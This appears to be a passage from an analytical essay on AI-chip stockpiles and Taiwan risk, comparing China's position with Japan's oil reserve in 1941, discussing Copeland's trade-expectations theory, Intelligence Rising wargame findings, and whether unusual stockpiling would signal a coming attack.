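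Any likely reserve is small by comparison. A $12 billion purchase would equal about 2% of American capacity, which American companies were planning to more than double within a year. Because a reserve can replace Taiwanese supply only once, while a factory does so every month, fears about American factories apply only weakly to stockpiles. They would apply more strongly if the government also stored the basic chips used in cars and medical equipment, whose loss would hurt far more voters.

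### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the best-known case of a shrinking stockpile pushing a country towards war. Time reported in 1941 that Japan imported 93% of its oil. About 80% of those imports came from the United States, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. Japan's oil consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941, according to the maritime security group CIMSEC.

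Japan occupied southern French Indochina in July 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July and banned oil exports to "aggressor countries" on 1 August, according to the Japanese archive JACAR. Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. Lehmann (2009) argues that it was purposeful and that US policy had cultivated Japan's dependence on American oil since soon after the First World War.

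The figure for Japan's reserves, about 43 million barrels, rests on a weaker source, the online article *American Oil Embargo On Japan*. If domestic wells supplied the 7% that Japan did not import, the stock would have lasted

43 million ÷ (32 million × 0.93) ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. That fits the other estimates fairly well. Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and *World War II*, an amateur history page, gives two years of normal use but only about one year of war. A Japanese planning document reproduced by ibiblio lists much shorter periods for individual products, such as six weeks for heavy oil and one to five months for aviation fuel. It may cover only part of the stocks. It also states what would follow: if the suppliers cut Japan off, Japan would have to take these materials by force within those periods.

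The United States would resume oil sales only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from China and Indochina. Japan refused, and its reserve shrank as the talks went on. *Time* reported a growing belief in Japan that the Americans were dragging out the negotiations to waste its oil. Both *V* and Japan's chance of winning a later war were falling every month.

Japan could not have fought without its oil reserve, but the reserve also allowed time for talks. Another 10 million barrels would have lasted about four months, allowing more time, though nobody can know whether the talks would have succeeded.

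### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state dependent on trade has good reason to stay at peace if it expects the trade to continue, but has a reason to fight if it expects to lose it. He used cases like this one to settle a dispute between liberals, who argue that trade keeps the peace because war would end the trade, and realists, who argue that a country dependent on others may fight to secure what it needs. According to a roundtable of scholars published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Copeland holds that each side is right under different conditions.

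In the notation used for China, the theory is mostly about *e*. A larger *L* discourages war when *e* is high, but when *e* is close to zero, *L* no longer makes war any worse than peace, and a state that could capture the missing supply may gain by attacking. By August 1941, Japan had little hope of buying American oil on terms it would accept, and it could seize oil fields in the Dutch East Indies.

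The theory itself has weaknesses. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Copeland does not explain where expectations come from, which makes them hard to predict, citing *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Snyder's (2016) review of Copeland's book. They also note that trade can have opposite effects on the two sides of a dispute. If war would hurt one side more, its opponent may press harder, so the overall effect of trade on war may be impossible to determine. If China depended heavily on foreign chips, it might be more cautious, but Washington or Taipei might then take bigger risks.

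Copeland also assumes that states mainly want security. Hu (2021), in a Chinese review of the book, contrasts this with goals such as national honour and social cohesion. Hsiao sees similar goals behind Beijing's policy on Taiwan, so Copeland's theory may leave out what matters most in this case.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Accelerators, unlike oil, are not consumed when they are used. Japan would have burned about 70% of its oil reserve in a year. Over the same period, at the highest failure rate in Meta's data, China would lose about 9% of its accelerators, and its own factories would make more than enough to replace them.

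The Japanese navy also could not sail without fuel, whereas China's forces can fight without new AI chips. China already has far more AI chips than its military is likely to need at once.

Japan was able to use the oil fields it captured in the Second World War. In August 1943 its tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels of oil a month from the conquered territories, according to Financial History (2020). That is 21 million barrels a year, or two-thirds of what Japan had used in 1941, though American submarines later cut the flow sharply. TSMC's plants would be far harder to restart than an oil well, so China has less to gain from conquering Taiwan than Japan had from its conquests.

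Delay also affects China differently than it affected Japan. Japan's oil was running out and it had no good substitute, while Chinese chip production is growing. Waiting therefore gives China more computing capacity than it had before, but can still leave it further behind the United States, whose capacity has been growing much faster. An ageing stockpile creates a deadline for leaders only if they think their relative position in AI will decide something important. Belfield's plan to enforce rules by withholding chips depends on states caring about that relative position.

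The comparison with Japan in 1941 holds better for expectations, because Beijing, like Tokyo, might decide that no concession it could accept would restore its supply. But China's position in 2026 was less desperate than Japan's had been. Washington had cleared H200 sales to around ten Chinese companies, according to Pham and Scholten, and Beijing itself was limiting what those companies could buy.

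### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Strategy games offer another kind of evidence, because they let people face these choices before a real crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop extremely powerful AI.

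The desire for computing power motivated China's moves on Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games, but the facilitators concluded that Taiwan "often comes up but is not determinative". Players usually made little use of military force until near the end of a game. When they used it earlier, it was mostly over Taiwan or in a naval blockade of China. Losing the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations between the teams less stable.

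The greater danger came in the last stage, when one side was about to win. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. After running the games, the facilitators were much more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict. The games support the fear in *The Manhattan Trap* more than the idea that China would invade to get factories.

The facilitators' findings come from a structured discussion among three people who also helped design the game. They had built a race for powerful AI into it, and later added a rule for computing power at a player's request. Players who know that chips help them win will naturally fight over them. Most players were young, educated and affluent, and came from Europe and North America. Many were less comfortable playing China than a Western country, and it is unclear how well they imitated the Chinese leadership.

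The sample is also small. If "most recent" meant 15 games and computing power was decisive in five of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 62%, and it would cover only how often players like these behave this way. Of the twelve recurring patterns, the closest to stockpiling is that players tried to accumulate researchers, data and computing power. So the games show that people playing China can find chips a convincing reason to attack, but not whether a team with a large stock of chips would be quicker or slower to attack.

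### Would unusual stockpiling warn of an attack?

A government that planned an attack would have good reason to fill its warehouses first. Whether others should treat full warehouses as a warning depends on how often they appear for other reasons. If *a* is the chance of an attack in a given year, *s* the chance of seeing unusual stockpiling before an attack, and *f* the chance of seeing it in a year without one, then

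chance of attack after seeing stockpiling = *a* × *s* ÷ (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year (*a*) is 5%, and the chance of unusual stockpiling in a year with an attack (*s*) is 80%. If unusual stockpiling also happens in half of all peaceful years, seeing it raises the chance of an attack only to about 8%. If it happens in one peaceful year in ten, the chance rises to about 30%.

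For AI chips and memory, China is much closer to the first case. Its companies stocked up before American export controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and no attack followed. Another rush in 2027 would most likely mean that buyers expected another ban.

Some purchases would be harder to explain that way. Chinese companies have installed most of the accelerators they bought, so a large idle reserve would be unusual, particularly while Chinese developers are short of computing power. It would also be harder to explain buying up ordinary chips that no one has threatened to ban, or suddenly buying chips, fuel and food together.

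The US government can see some of China's stockpiling. Exporters of H200s need licences, so the government learns about Chinese orders through Nvidia. Domino Theory suggests that this exposure is one reason Beijing is reluctant to buy them. Smuggled chips and Huawei's own production are much harder to count, and a government preparing a surprise attack would presumably prefer those sources.

An American reserve could also give Beijing a false warning. If Washington suddenly bought three months' worth of accelerators and stored them, Beijing might conclude that the United States expected a war or was preparing to do without Taiwan. Pham and Scholten describe a similar problem with self-sufficiency, which each side pursues for its own safety but which leaves both less safe. Buying a small share of output every year would look less alarming than one large order.
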